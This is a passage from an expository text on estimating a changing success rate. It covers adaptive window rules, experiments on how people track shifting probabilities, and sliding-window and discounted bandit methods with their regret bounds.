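The doubling rule's error hardly depends on the noise, which suggests that most of the error is bias from overly long windows. On the coin-flip signal, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, so 0.21 is not much of an improvement. Baby and colleagues used the theoretical constants for the doubling rule, explaining that it is unclear how to tune them while data are arriving. The comparison therefore partly tests those constants, and a recalibrated doubling rule might do much better.

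When the noise level was unknown, the doubling rule beat Haar wavelets on the coin-flip signal, with errors of 0.20 to 0.22 against 0.24 to 0.29, but it was still far behind on the oscillating signal. Wins and losses near a rate of 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the noisier end of these tests, where smoother wavelets had a smaller advantage.

Their real data were apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023. Each month they chose among ten price models, using noisy estimates of each model's recent accuracy. They compared wavelets with the adaptive window from *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. With 1% of the sales set aside to measure accuracy, Haar wavelets had the lower error, 0.0722 against 0.0790. With 5% set aside, the adaptive window did slightly better, 0.0719 against 0.0736. Smoother wavelets did worse than Haar wavelets in both cases,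 probably because prices moved abruptly.

### Setting the threshold by resampling

A player can use recent outcomes to estimate how much an average varies by chance, instead of choosing a constant. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, apply this to Huang and Wang's rule. For each shorter window of i outcomes, they draw i outcomes at random from it, with replacement, and recompute the estimate. They repeat this 500 or 1,000 times and usually set the threshold so that 90% of the resampled estimates fall within that distance of the original estimate. For a success rate, this permits a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

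In matching pennies, suppose the player considers windows of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 rounds. The last ten rounds contain three wins, a rate of 0.3. A resample of them contains between one and five wins about 92% of the time, so the largest permitted difference is 0.2. The averages of the last 25, 30, 35 and 40 rounds all differ from 0.3 by more than that. The average of the last 20 rounds is 0.50, just within the limit, so the player estimates a rate of 0.50, which is the break-even rate.

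With a low threshold, the player often discards good data. If the rate is constant, a comparison between a short window and a much longer one rejects the longer one about 10% of the time, and the player makes many such comparisons. Li and colleagues describe a correction for the number of comparisons but don't use it in their experiments because it is too conservative.

They forecast value at risk, the loss that an investment will stay below with a given probability, here 95%. In effect, they estimate the loss level at which the success rate is 95%. They ran 1,000 simulations of each setting with 2,000 observations. The table shows the total excess loss of each method, so lower is better.

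| How the average changed | Resampled threshold | Huang and Wang's threshold | Last 250 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 35.4 |
| Two jumps | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 72.6 |
| Slow wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 57.8 |
| Random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| Random growth | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

The resampled threshold did best when the changes were large. When the average wandered, a fixed window of 250 observations did slightly better. Li and colleagues note that their method can lose some precision by choosing short windows. Huang and Wang's rule did little better than using the whole record in the last three settings, because its constant, C = 0.5, allows windows that are too long here. That value comes from a simulation of a different problem.

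Li and colleagues also forecast the risk of the S&P 500 index of US shares each day from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They used C = 0.05 for Huang and Wang's rule, a tenth of the value in the simulations, and the two methods performed similarly. The average forecast loss was 2.264 with the resampled threshold, 2.315 with Huang and Wang's rule, 2.357 with the last 250 days and 2.445 with the whole record. Huang and Wang's rule had a lower loss than the resampled threshold during the 2008 financial crisis (3.185 against 3.251) and the COVID-19 crash (3.875 against 4.050). During the turmoil over US tariffs in 2025, a fixed window of 750 days narrowly beat both.

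### Changes that the record cannot show

Like the cumulative-sum test, all these methods are slow to notice small changes. After a long record at the old rate, a player who requires a difference of three standard deviations needs about 56 rounds on average to notice a fall of 0.2, about 225 for a fall of 0.1 and about 900 for a fall of 0.05. Mazzetto describes a proof that this limitation applies to any method, even one that adapts to the data. For each method, some pattern of drift makes the expected error at least of the order of the best trade-off between chance error and drift.

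No choice of window can account for a change after the last outcome either. Huang and Wang compare each estimate with the success rate in the next round, so their general bound includes a separate term for every jump between stretches. If the rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 between two rounds, even a perfect estimate of the old rate has a squared error of 0.16 in the second.

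## How people track a changing probability

The methods so far need a written record and some arithmetic, but people also track changing rates by impression alone. Psychologists measure how well they do this with a task in which a computer draws coloured rings from a box, one at a time. After each ring, a person sets a slider to their estimate of the share of one colour in the box. Now and then the computer changes the mix without notice. The share corresponds to the success rate in a repeated game, and each ring to the outcome of one round.

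### Estimates that stay put and then jump

Gallistel and colleagues (2014) gave the task its usual form. After each red or green ring, participants could drag the slider to a new estimate or click "Next" to keep the old one. Foucault and Meyniel (2024) report in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* that participants moved the slider only once every 18.1 draws on average. Participants' typical estimate was still close to the true share, whether that share was low or high. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people don't update their estimate after every ring, but hold a hypothesis about the current box and replace it when the evidence counts against it, like a player who restarts the count after detecting a change.

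Khaw, Stevens and Woodford ran a similar experiment in 2017, with eleven people who each saw 10,000 draws. After each draw there was a 0.5% chance of a new box, whose share of green could be anything from 0 to 100%. The participants knew this and earned money for accuracy. They adjusted the slider on 8.8% of draws, although the best possible estimate changes at least slightly after every draw.

The median estimate of the whole group was again close to the truth, but this is misleading because people's opposite errors cancelled out. In *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) reanalysed the data and found that some people kept their estimates close to 50% while others avoided the middle of the scale. With 10,000 draws per person, chance cannot explain these differences.

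They measured the errors against an ideal observer who knows how the boxes change and applies Bayes' rule. If B is the ideal estimate and R is the person's report, their model is

ln(R/(1 − R)) = a + b × ln(B/(1 − B)) + noise.

A person's estimates are too extreme if b is above 1 and too close to 50% if it is below 1. The best-fitting version gave each person separate values for a, b and the size of the noise. On the draws where people moved the slider, b averaged 1.03, so there was almost no bias overall. The noise was large, averaging 0.83. If the ideal estimate is 50% and a person has no bias, noise of this size puts about a third of their reports below 30% or above 70%.

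### Instructions and effort

Four studies, with 39 participants in total, had found that people's estimates stay put and then jump. In all four, participants knew that the mix could change, and moving the slider took more work than leaving it alone. In three, the true share also moved in steps, which could by itself produce stepwise estimates. The fourth, Ricci and Gallistel (2017), included a share that rose and fell smoothly, but the four participants in that condition still adjusted their estimates only every 12.2 draws, and the estimates were off by 0.156 on average.

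Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, tried to repeat that result with thirty people and the same interface. The earlier experimenters had told participants that the mix could change, but Forsgren and colleagues overlooked this and did not tell theirs. The average error was 0.328 when the mix completed a full wave every 200 draws, and 0.252 when it took 500 draws. Someone who kept the slider at the midpoint of the wave would have an error of at most 0.32, so people in the 200-draw condition did no better than that.

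They then ran a second experiment with sixty people and the slower wave. They warned half the participants that the mix might change after any draw. Half had the old slider, and half had one that followed the mouse, so entering a new estimate took almost no effort.

| Group | Average error | Draws between adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, easy slider | 0.284 | 7.9 |
| Warning, easy slider | 0.258 | 5.0 |
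| No warning, old slider | 0.314 | 39.6 |
| Warning, old slider | 0.160 | 10.1 |

Only the last group, whose conditions matched the earlier studies, resembled Ricci and Gallistel's participants. The warning halved the error with the old slider but barely reduced it with the easy one. Forsgren and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that people draw conclusions from the design of the task. If the mix changes and the slider is awkward to move, people may infer that the mix changes slowly enough to follow with occasional adjustments.

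Even the best group did much worse than a simple average of the last thirty draws, which has a typical error of about 0.07 for a wave of this length.

Foucault and Meyniel reduced the effort in a different way, by having the slider follow the participant's hand continuously. Their 96 participants saw a blue or yellow circle every 1.5 seconds and adjusted the slider every 1.4 circles on average. Foucault and Meyniel estimate that each adjustment in Gallistel's version took four to five seconds. At that rate, adjusting after all 1,000 rings would have taken more than an hour, but the average session lasted under 26 minutes.

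An unmoved slider therefore does not show that the person's belief has stayed the same. In an earlier reanalysis of the published data, Forsgren and colleagues found that a model combining continuous learning with a gradual build-up of evidence fit better than one in which people switch between hypotheses. In the combined model, a person's private estimate can change with every ring while the slider moves only occasionally.

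### Overreaction and underreaction

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed forty participants sequences of ten balls and asked after each ball how likely it was that a change had happened. Each sequence began with an urn of mostly red balls, and before every ball the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The chance of a switch each time (the hazard rate) was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The urns were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, so a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely after the switch. Participants knew all these numbers.

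The same balls can imply very different probabilities of a switch. If the first two balls are blue, the probability is 17% with a hazard rate of 5% and 60/40 urns, but 96% with a hazard rate of 20% and 90/10 urns. Massey and Wu predicted that people would give too much weight to the balls and too little to the process that produced them, which they called system neglect. People would then overreact, relative to the ideal, when changes are rare and the evidence is weak, and underreact when changes are common and the evidence is clear.

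The idea comes from Griffin and Tversky's earlier work on coins. Suppose a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. Four heads in five tosses seems more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the second result is stronger evidence for heads, because heads lead by four instead of three. People judged by the proportion and gave too little weight to the number of tosses.

The results followed the predicted order, but people underreacted in eleven of the twelve settings. With 90/10 urns and a 20% hazard rate, a blue ball raised the stated probability by 0.116, when it should have raised it by 0.231. With 60/40 urns and a 2% hazard rate, the rise was 0.022 and should have been 0.056. The shortfall was larger in the first setting in absolute terms, but smaller as a proportion of the correct rise.

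In the fitted model, people responded to the settings, but not enough. Hazard rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% affected their answers as if they were about 3%, 6%, 7% and 10%, so a tenfold range shrank to a threefold one. A blue ball that was 1.5 times as likely after a switch counted as if it were 2.1 times as likely, and one that was 9 times as likely counted as if it were 5.5 times as likely.

Random mistakes could cause some of this pattern. If the right answer is close to 100%, mistakes will mostly make people's estimates too low, which looks like underreaction. So Massey and Wu ran a second experiment, choosing sequences that had the same right answer in different settings, and the pattern remained.

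Participants in the first experiment faced a new combination of urns and hazard rate in each sequence, so they had little chance to get used to any one combination. Li, Massey and Wu (2025, *Learning to detect change*) gave each of 240 students twenty sequences in a single setting, and told them after each sequence whether and when the switch had happened. This time people clearly overreacted in the stable, noisy settings. They underreacted most with 90/10 urns and hazard rates of 5% or more, and with 75/25 urns and a hazard rate of 20%.

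Experience helped only a little. Of 48 comparisons between settings, 43 went in the direction that system neglect predicts, and 40 still did in the last four sequences. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for perfect calculation and $8.00 for always answering 50%. Only 55% of them earned more as they went along, which is not significantly more than half. Most of the improvement came with the 90/10 urns.

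A simple rule helps explain why. After a blue ball, the person raises their probability estimate by a fixed amount, and after a red ball they change it by another fixed amount, usually downwards. If the amounts are chosen well for each setting, the rule comes close to the ideal answers in all of them. The best increase after a blue ball is 5 percentage points with 60/40 urns and a 2% hazard rate, and 58 points with 90/10 urns and a 20% hazard rate. A person who adds 25 points in both settings overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

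Learning the right amounts is hard when the sequences are noisy, because the amounts that work best for one sequence may do badly on the next. With 75/25 urns and a 10% hazard rate, the best amounts for one of the sequences would have earned anywhere from −$0.64 to $0.77 on the others. Li and colleagues found that people learned more when the feedback was consistent from one sequence to the next.

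The evidence does not settle why people use the settings too little. In a brain-imaging study with a similar task, Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found that people treated hazard rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as about 4%, 5% and 7%. A reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the article, agreed that people distinguished too little between settings but argued that several processes could produce this result:

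- People may pull each number towards the average of the numbers they see in the experiment.
- Some people may ignore the numbers altogether.
- People may hold accurate beliefs but report probabilities that are too close to 50%.
- People may give too little weight to extreme probabilities.

Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with the main alternatives, and that their own aim was not to compare every possible model. The matched sequences do count against the third explanation on its own, because a shift towards 50% should affect two settings equally when the right answer is the same in both. The experiment by Li, Massey and Wu counts against the first, because each participant saw only one setting and so had no experiment-wide average to be drawn to. People may still be drawn to a hazard rate that seems typical from everyday life. The other two explanations remain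 possible, although ignoring the numbers is an extreme form of system neglect.

If the pattern carries over to games, players will tend to abandon a good move too soon after a bad run against a steady opponent, and to keep a bad move too long after a changeable opponent has clearly shifted. But players rarely know how often an opponent changes (the hazard rate), so they have to learn that too.

### Volatility and noise

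A good learner should use a higher learning rate when the success rate changes more often, and a lower one when outcomes are noisier. Most experiments on the effect of more frequent changes follow Behrens and colleagues (2007). Their participants chose between two options and had to learn the changing probability that each would pay. They used a higher average learning rate in a block of trials with many changes than in a block with none. Their learning rates also closely matched those of a Bayesian learner, according to *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019).

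Later studies have also usually found that learning rates rise with volatility. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. These rates are so high that the effective memory was only about four outcomes even with no volatility, and less than two with high volatility.

At least one study found a contrary result. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* compared adolescents and adults in a foraging game. Both groups used a lower learning rate when the environment was volatile. They adapted instead by choosing more randomly, which helped them collect more rewards.

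An average over a block does not show how people respond to a single change. Someone could have two fixed habits, repeating earlier choices in calm blocks and switching after every loss in volatile ones. Foucault and Meyniel avoided this problem by calculating a learning rate for every observation from the slider's movements. Participants' learning rates rose after a change and were still higher than before at the eighth observation. An ideal observer's learning rate follows almost the same curve.

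The same people also estimated the position of a hidden person from where snowballs landed. Their learning rate jumped to nearly 1 at the first snowball after a move and then quickly fell, because one snowball in an unexpected place is strong evidence of a move. One blue circle is only weak evidence that the share of blue has changed, so with colours the learning rate depended more on how uncertain the estimate already was. After a change, an ideal observer sees a few surprising outcomes, becomes less sure of the old estimate, and so gives more weight to each new outcome for a while. The Kalman filter likewise uses a high learning rate in its early rounds, when its estimate is still uncertain.

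Participants' estimates of the share of blue correlated with the ideal estimates at 0.80. Foucault and Meyniel showed everyone the same sequences, so they could separate shared errors from those that varied between people. Shared errors made up only about 17% of the squared distance from the ideal estimates. As in Khaw, Stevens and Woodford's data, estimates were close to ideal on average, but individual reports were noisy.

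The evidence that people adjust to noise is weaker. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025), seventy people chose between two shapes that won and lost varying amounts of money. The volatility and noise of these amounts varied between blocks of sixty trials. Learning rates rose with volatility, as expected, but noise had no consistent effect. When volatility was low, people used a higher learning rate for noisier outcomes, when they should have used a lower one.

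Volatility and noise are hard to tell apart because both make outcomes vary more, but they affect the order of outcomes differently. An unusually high outcome caused by noise tends to be followed by an ordinary one, while after a lasting rise the next outcomes stay high. A learner who can't use this difference will confuse the two. In the simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, learners with no concept of noise used higher learning rates when noise increased, and learners with no concept of volatility used lower ones when volatility increased.

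Pulcu and Browning made a similar comparison with a Bayesian model that estimates both volatility and noise. When they removed its ability to follow changes in one of them, its learning rates did not match people's. When they instead made both estimates coarser, so that the model could distinguish only a few levels of each, it behaved much like the participants. Pulcu and Browning conclude that people respond sensibly to their own estimates of noise, but that these estimates are imprecise, so people mistake some noise for volatility.

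Pulcu and Browning note, however, that people do lower their learning rate when the experimenter explicitly signals the noise level, or when the noise is obviously much smaller than the changes. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* cites work in which people distinguished noise from change and adjusted in the right direction for both, to varying degrees.

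A player tracking amounts of money has to estimate the chance variance of those amounts separately, but for wins and losses it follows from the success rate. But a player who mistakes chance variation for changes in the success rate will still use too high a learning rate.

### What a good fit shows about the method

Norton and colleagues tested directly which method people use. Eleven observers sorted tilted ellipses into two categories, A and B, whose typical angles overlapped. For an ambiguous ellipse, the best answer depends on how common A is at the time. Every 80 to 120 trials, the share of A jumped to another of five values between 20% and 80%. Observers learned the right category after every trial, but did not know how often the share would change. In one version of the task they pressed a key to name the category, and in the other they set a dividing line between the categories before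 each ellipse appeared.

The researchers compared many models of how observers estimated the share. The best of the simpler ones was an exponential average pulled towards equal odds:

estimate = w × running average + (1 − w) × 0.5.

The exponential average fitted people's behaviour better than an ideal observer using the run-length method, and better than versions of that observer with a single mistaken belief about the task. It fitted no better than a more flexible Bayesian observer that could be wrong about both the spacing of the changes and the possible shares, and that also leaned towards equal odds. Norton and colleagues prefer the exponential average because it is simpler and easier for a brain to carry out, but acknowledge that the fits do not distinguish between the two models.

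The fitted numbers are also hard to interpret as measurements of memory. In the key-press version, α was 0.17, an effective memory of about 11 trials, and w was 0.58, which turned a running average of 0.80 into an estimate of 0.67. When the model left out the pull towards equal odds, the fitted α for the same responses fell to 0.04, an effective memory of 49 trials. Cautious responses can come from a long memory or from a short memory with a pull towards 50%, so the fitted memory depends on whether the model includes the pull.

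The pull may not be a mistake either. The five shares average 50%, and a short memory gives a noisy estimate, so moving the estimate towards 50% reduces its error. If we ignore the lag after each jump, the best w is about 0.70 for α = 0.17 and about 0.64 for α = 0.22, the value in the version with the dividing line. The fitted values of 0.58 and 0.74 are not far from these. The short memory is harder to justify, because the formula for random drift, applied to jumps of this size and frequency, gives a best learning rate of only roughly 0.07.

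People may not have a fixed memory length that carries over between tasks. The eleven observers did both versions, and their fitted learning rates in one were almost uncorrelated with their rates in the other (−0.14). With only eleven people, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, though not a very strong one.

The fits rule out some methods but do not show which procedure people follow. None of Norton's observers behaved as if the share were always 50%. Foucault and Meyniel's participants cannot have been using a single fixed learning rate, because their learning rates rose after changes, and adding random noise to a simulated learner did not reproduce this rise. But any method that gives more weight to new outcomes when the estimate is uncertain would produce a similar rise, whether it is the full run-length calculation or a cruder mixture of a few running averages.

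The methods should differ most when the rate has been constant for a long time. An exponential average keeps moving with every outcome, while an ideal observer's estimate settles. Norton's observers kept moving their dividing lines during these stretches, which seems to favour the exponential average. But an observer using the run-length method would also keep moving if they believed changes were more frequent than they are. When Norton and colleagues allowed for such a belief, the fitted observers expected changes at least every 50 to 70 trials instead of every 80 to 120. To tell the two methods apart, an experimenter would need to ask about more than the estimate. In a study by Heilbron and Meyniel that Norton and colleagues cite, models with and without explicit change points gave similar estimates, but people's reports of their confidence made the models easier to distinguish.

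## Choosing actions on an uncertain, changing rate

A player estimates a success rate to choose an action, so an error matters only if it changes that choice. In matching pennies, heads is the better choice when its success rate is above 50%. Suppose the true rate is 60%. A player who estimates 70% still shows heads, so the error does no harm. A player who estimates 49% is off by about as much but shows tails, and wins only 40% of the rounds.

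Suppose a risky option pays 1 when it succeeds, and its success rate, long steady at 0.6, starts falling by 0.002 per round. A safe option always pays 0.45, so the two options break even after 75 rounds of decline. If we ignore chance, a player who switches when the average of the last 50 outcomes falls to 0.45 switches about 25 rounds late, and one who uses the last 200 outcomes switches about 98 rounds late. The loss per round starts at zero and grows by 0.002 each round, so the total loss grows with the square of the delay, reaching about 0.6 for the 50-round window and 9.6 for the 200-round window.

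A 10-round window looks best by this measure because it is only about five rounds late, but even while the rate is still 0.6, the last ten outcomes contain four wins or fewer about 17% of the time. If the player sees the risky option's outcomes even when taking the safe one, as in matching pennies, where the opponent's coin is always visible, a player using a 10-round window leaves the risky option about once every 25 rounds and returns equally often. This lowers the player's expected payoff by about 2.5 per hundred rounds before the decline starts. With a 50-round window, the average is below break-even only 1.6% of the time, and the loss is about 0.24 per hundred rounds.

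### The best window for deciding

When the success rate falls steadily through the break-even rate over a long period, by d per round, a player whose estimate is off by e switches about e/d rounds early or late and loses about e²/(2d). The expected loss is therefore the mean squared error divided by 2d, which accounts for both kinds of error. With d = 0.002, this is about 6.3 for a 10-round window, 1.9 for 50 rounds and 10.2 for 200. The window with the lowest mean squared error, about 50 rounds, also gives the smallest loss.

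In some games, a more accurate estimate can lead to worse choices, because the loss depends on which side of break-even the estimate falls. If break-even is 0.45 and the rate wanders between 0.6 and 0.8, the average of the whole record may be a poor estimate, but it always leads to the right choice. A short window gives a more up-to-date estimate but occasionally leads to the wrong choice.

The best window for choosing actions can also be shorter than the best window for estimating the rate. Suppose the rate jumps between 0.9 and 0.1 every thousand rounds. A window of about 20 rounds has the smallest mean squared error, but a window of about 10 loses the least reward. When the rate is 0.9, ten outcomes estimate it only roughly, but they almost never include fewer than five wins.

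Wrong choices also matter less when the options are close. If the risky option's rate is 0.46, a 200-round average falls below the break-even rate of 0.45 almost 40% of the time, but each wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by only 0.01.

### Options the player has stopped trying

In many games, known as bandit problems, the player sees only the outcome of the chosen option, which makes a changing rate much harder to follow. If the player in the example stops taking the risky option after an unlucky run, they see no new outcomes that could correct the mistake. With a 10-round window and a constant rate of 0.6, this usually happens within a hundred rounds, and the player then loses 0.15 per round for the rest of the game.

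A rejected option can also improve without the player noticing. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Trovò, Paladino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a long clinical trial in which the disease may mutate, so that the best treatment slowly stops working and one that did nothing at first becomes the best.

The player therefore has to retry rejected options from time to time. Suppose one option always yields 0.5, and the other has a success rate of 0.4 that will rise to 0.6 at some unknown time in a game of 10,000 rounds. Each retry before the rise loses 0.1 on average. With the test by Ross and colleagues for a change between two unknown rates, the player needs about 34 outcomes to notice the rise. If the player retries every m rounds, they lose up to 1,000/m on retries before the rise and about 3.4m by noticing it late. The total loss is smallest, about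 117, when m is about 17. It is about 217 when the player retries every five rounds and about 350 when they retry every hundred.

In a game of a million rounds with one such rise, the best interval is about 170 rounds and the loss is about 1,170. The loss grows with the square root of the game's length, so a game 100 times as long has only ten times the loss.

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, turn this idea into a general method. The player takes any method designed for constant rates and adds three steps to it:

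1. At regular intervals, the player tries each option on a fixed list once, whatever the estimates are.
2. The player runs a change test on the outcomes of these forced tries.
3. If the test finds a change in any option, the player discards everything and starts again.

The player does not need to know the number or size of the changes in advance, but the guarantee on the method's losses holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. In experiments on nine kinds of bandit problem, the method lost less than every method it was compared with, including some that were given in advance how much the rates would change.

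Gerogiannis and colleagues also discuss a rival method, MASTER, which looks for changes by checking whether a player's losses are larger than they should be if the rates were constant. They report that its thresholds are too high for it to detect any change in games of practical length, and that someone recently found an error in the published proof of its guarantee. They therefore compare against it only in experiments.

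### A bonus for uncertainty

Another approach, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, adds a bonus to each option's estimate, with a larger bonus for options that have fewer recent outcomes. The player chooses the option with the highest total, called the index. An option with a low estimate but few recent outcomes may have the highest index, so the player tries it again.

In 2011, Garivier and Moulines, in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions of this rule for changing rates. In the sliding-window version, the player counts only outcomes from the last τ rounds. A standard form of the index is

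average of the option's outcomes in the window + √(2 ln τ / N),

where N is the number of times the player chose the option in those rounds. All options share the same τ rounds. If the player stops choosing an option, its outcomes leave the window one by one, its N shrinks and its bonus grows. If none remain, the player tries the option immediately.

In the discounted version, the player keeps discounted counts of wins and tries for each option, and these replace the average and N in the index. The bonus of an unused option also grows, because its discounted count of tries keeps shrinking.

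The bonus protects the player against missing a change, but it is expensive when nothing changes. Take two options with constant rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The player's choices settle where the two indices are about equal, which gives the following shares:

| Window | Share of rounds on the worse option | Loss per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 58 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 6 |

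A player who chose at random would lose 100 per 1,000 rounds, so a 100-round window avoids less than half of that loss. The loss with the window also continues as long as the game does, because the results showing that the worse option is worse keep dropping out of the window.

Trovò and colleagues use random draws instead of a bonus. For each option, the player draws a random rate from a beta distribution based on the option's wins and losses in the window, then chooses the option with the highest draw. If an option has no outcomes in the window, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be drawn, so the player would choose it about 40% of the time over an option whose rate is known to be about 0.6. Trovò and colleagues prove limits on the losses for both sudden and smooth changes, and in their simulations the method lost much less than earlier ones.

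One reason to choose a window over a change test is that tests often require the player to know the smallest change that could happen. The method by Gerogiannis and colleagues does not need that number, but it can still miss small changes.

### Regret against a changing best option

Regret is the reward a player loses by not choosing the best option in every round. An older measure compares the player with the single best option for the whole game. Suppose two options have success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and swap them halfway through 1,000 rounds. Choosing either option throughout earns about 500, so a player who earns 500 has no regret by the older measure. Always choosing the better option would earn about 700, so the player's regret by the first measure is about 200.

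If the rates can change without limit, no method can guarantee low regret of this kind. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total change. They take the largest change in any option's rate each round and require the sum of these changes over the game to stay within a variation budget V. A single drop from 0.7 to 0.3 adds 0.4 to this sum, and so does a drift of 0.002 per round for 200 rounds.

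For K options and T rounds, they prove that every method has a regret of at least some constant times (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in the worst case. The proof constructs a difficult game for V = 1:

1. Divide the game into blocks of B rounds. In each block, one option chosen at random has a rate of 0.5 + ε, and the others have 0.5.
2. Set ε to about 1/√B. The player then cannot reliably identify the better option before the block ends.
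3. The player loses about εB, or √B, in each block. There are T/B blocks, so the total loss is about T/√B.
4. Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but they also use up more of the budget. The shortest blocks that the budget allows have about T^(2/3) rounds, and the total loss is then about T^(2/3).

A game of a million rounds can be divided into a hundred blocks of 10,000 rounds, with the better option in each block having an advantage of only 0.01. If the player tries each of two options 5,000 times in a block, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the advantage itself. The player learns a little about each block, but that knowledge is useless in the next one.

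Besbes and colleagues show that a player can nearly match this limit by restarting a standard method at fixed intervals. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, obtain the same order of regret with versions of UCB that use restarts or a sliding window, and nearly the same with discounting. They assume that the player knows V/T, the average change per round. With restarts, the best interval is about K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, or about 12,600 for two options, a million rounds and V = 1. The interval is proportional to (V/T)^(−2/3), and the best window for estimating a rate under steady drift is proportional to the drift per round raised to the same power.

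Setting the wrong budget for total change can weaken the guarantee on regret. In an example by Besbes and colleagues, the player assumes that the total change stays constant as the number of rounds T grows, but it actually grows as T^(1/4). The guaranteed regret is then of order T^(11/12) instead of T^(3/4), which is ten times larger at a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

The problem is easier when the number of changes is limited than when their total size is limited. Garivier and Moulines prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √T when rates change abruptly, and that both of their methods match this bound up to a logarithmic factor. To match it, the player must know the number of changes and use it to choose the window or the learning rate. These guarantees also assume that the player's choices do not affect the rates, which is false if an opponent is learning.

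### How past outcomes delay a switch

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that the sliding-window result is less favourable than it looks. They start with methods that never discard or discount old outcomes. After a change, these methods still rank the options by earlier outcomes, and may need a lot of new evidence to reverse that ranking. Mendelson and Tadmor call this belief inertia. In their examples, each option gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with no randomness, and there is at most one change.

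The simplest method is to try every option a few times and then stay with the best. Suppose two options give rewards of 0 and 1 for the first twenty rounds and then swap. A player who commits after round 20 to the option that did better gets no reward for the rest of the game.

A more flexible method is to choose the option with the best average most of the time and a random option with probability ε. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, while the other pays 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. If the player has seen 50 zeros from the second option, it takes 50 ones to raise its average to 0.5, the first option's average. The player tries the second option at the same rate before and after the change, so collecting those ones takes about as long as collecting the zeros did. A higher ε speeds this up but leads to more random choices. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case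 regret is at least T/8 for every ε.

UCB seems safer because the bonus encourages the player to try neglected options. Yet their next example also works against a player who uses UCB on the whole record. Here is a version with two options and 10,000 rounds:

1. Both options pay 0 for the first 1,200 rounds. The indices stay tied, so the player tries each option 600 times.
2. One option then starts to pay 1, and the other starts to pay 0.175. The indices are equal, so the player has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one first.
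3. If that happens, the average of the wrong option rises slightly. This increase is slightly larger than the fall in its bonus, so its index is now the higher one.
4. The same thing happens in every later round. The index of the better option stays at 0.175, because its average is still 0 and its bonus does not change.

The player gets 0.175 per round until the end, although the other option gives 1, and loses about 7,260. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that in any game with K options and T rounds, where T is more than 32K ln T, the worst-case regret is more than 0.3 × (1 − 1/K) × T. With two options, this bound is 15% of the maximum reward. The result also holds if the bonus grows slowly with the number of rounds.

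### Why no window length is safe

A sliding window eventually drops the old zeros, so this example is not enough to draw a conclusion about players who forget old results. Mendelson and Tadmor therefore use two games, one where short windows do badly and one where long windows do.

In the first game, the rewards never change. One option gives a small reward Δ and the others give 0. If the player has rarely tried the other options within the current window, at least one of them has a large bonus, and for small enough Δ its index is higher than the best option's. So whenever the player chooses the best option, the other options must make up at least 15% of the window. Each choice of a worse option appears in at most τ later windows, so the player must keep making such choices. Counting them shows that the player spends at least 3/23, or about 13%, of the rounds after the first window on worse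 options.

Each of these choices adds Δ to the loss. The loss is greatest when Δ is just small enough that the player can't avoid the worse options, which makes Δ proportional to √(K ln τ / τ). The total loss is therefore of order T × √(K ln τ / τ), which shrinks as the window gets longer.

In the second game, the rewards change only once. Every option gives a reward of 0 until the player has tried each about 2.75 × ln τ times. Then one option starts to give 1 and the others about 0.85. If the player first picks one of the others after the change, its index stays ahead, as in the UCB example, until the old zeros begin to leave the window. The loss is more than τ/42, so it grows with the window. With two options and a window of 50,000 rounds, thirty zeros per option keep the player from the better option for almost 50,000 rounds, with a probability of at least one half.

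The table applies their formulas to two options and a million rounds. The figures are lower bounds on the expected regret.

| Window | Game with no change | Game with one change |
|---|---|---|
| 7,400 | 9,500 | 570 |
| 50,000 | 3,900 | 3,800 |
| 500,000 | 810 | 39,000 |

The best the player can do is to balance the two losses, which happens at a window of order T^(2/3), apart from factors that depend on K and ln T. The theorem states that for every window from K to T rounds, the worst-case regret is at least

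(1/20) × (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

or T/20 if that is smaller. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* had already found an upper limit of order T^(2/3) for sliding windows, but without a proof that a window could not do better. Mendelson and Tadmor supply that proof for the standard sliding-window rule.

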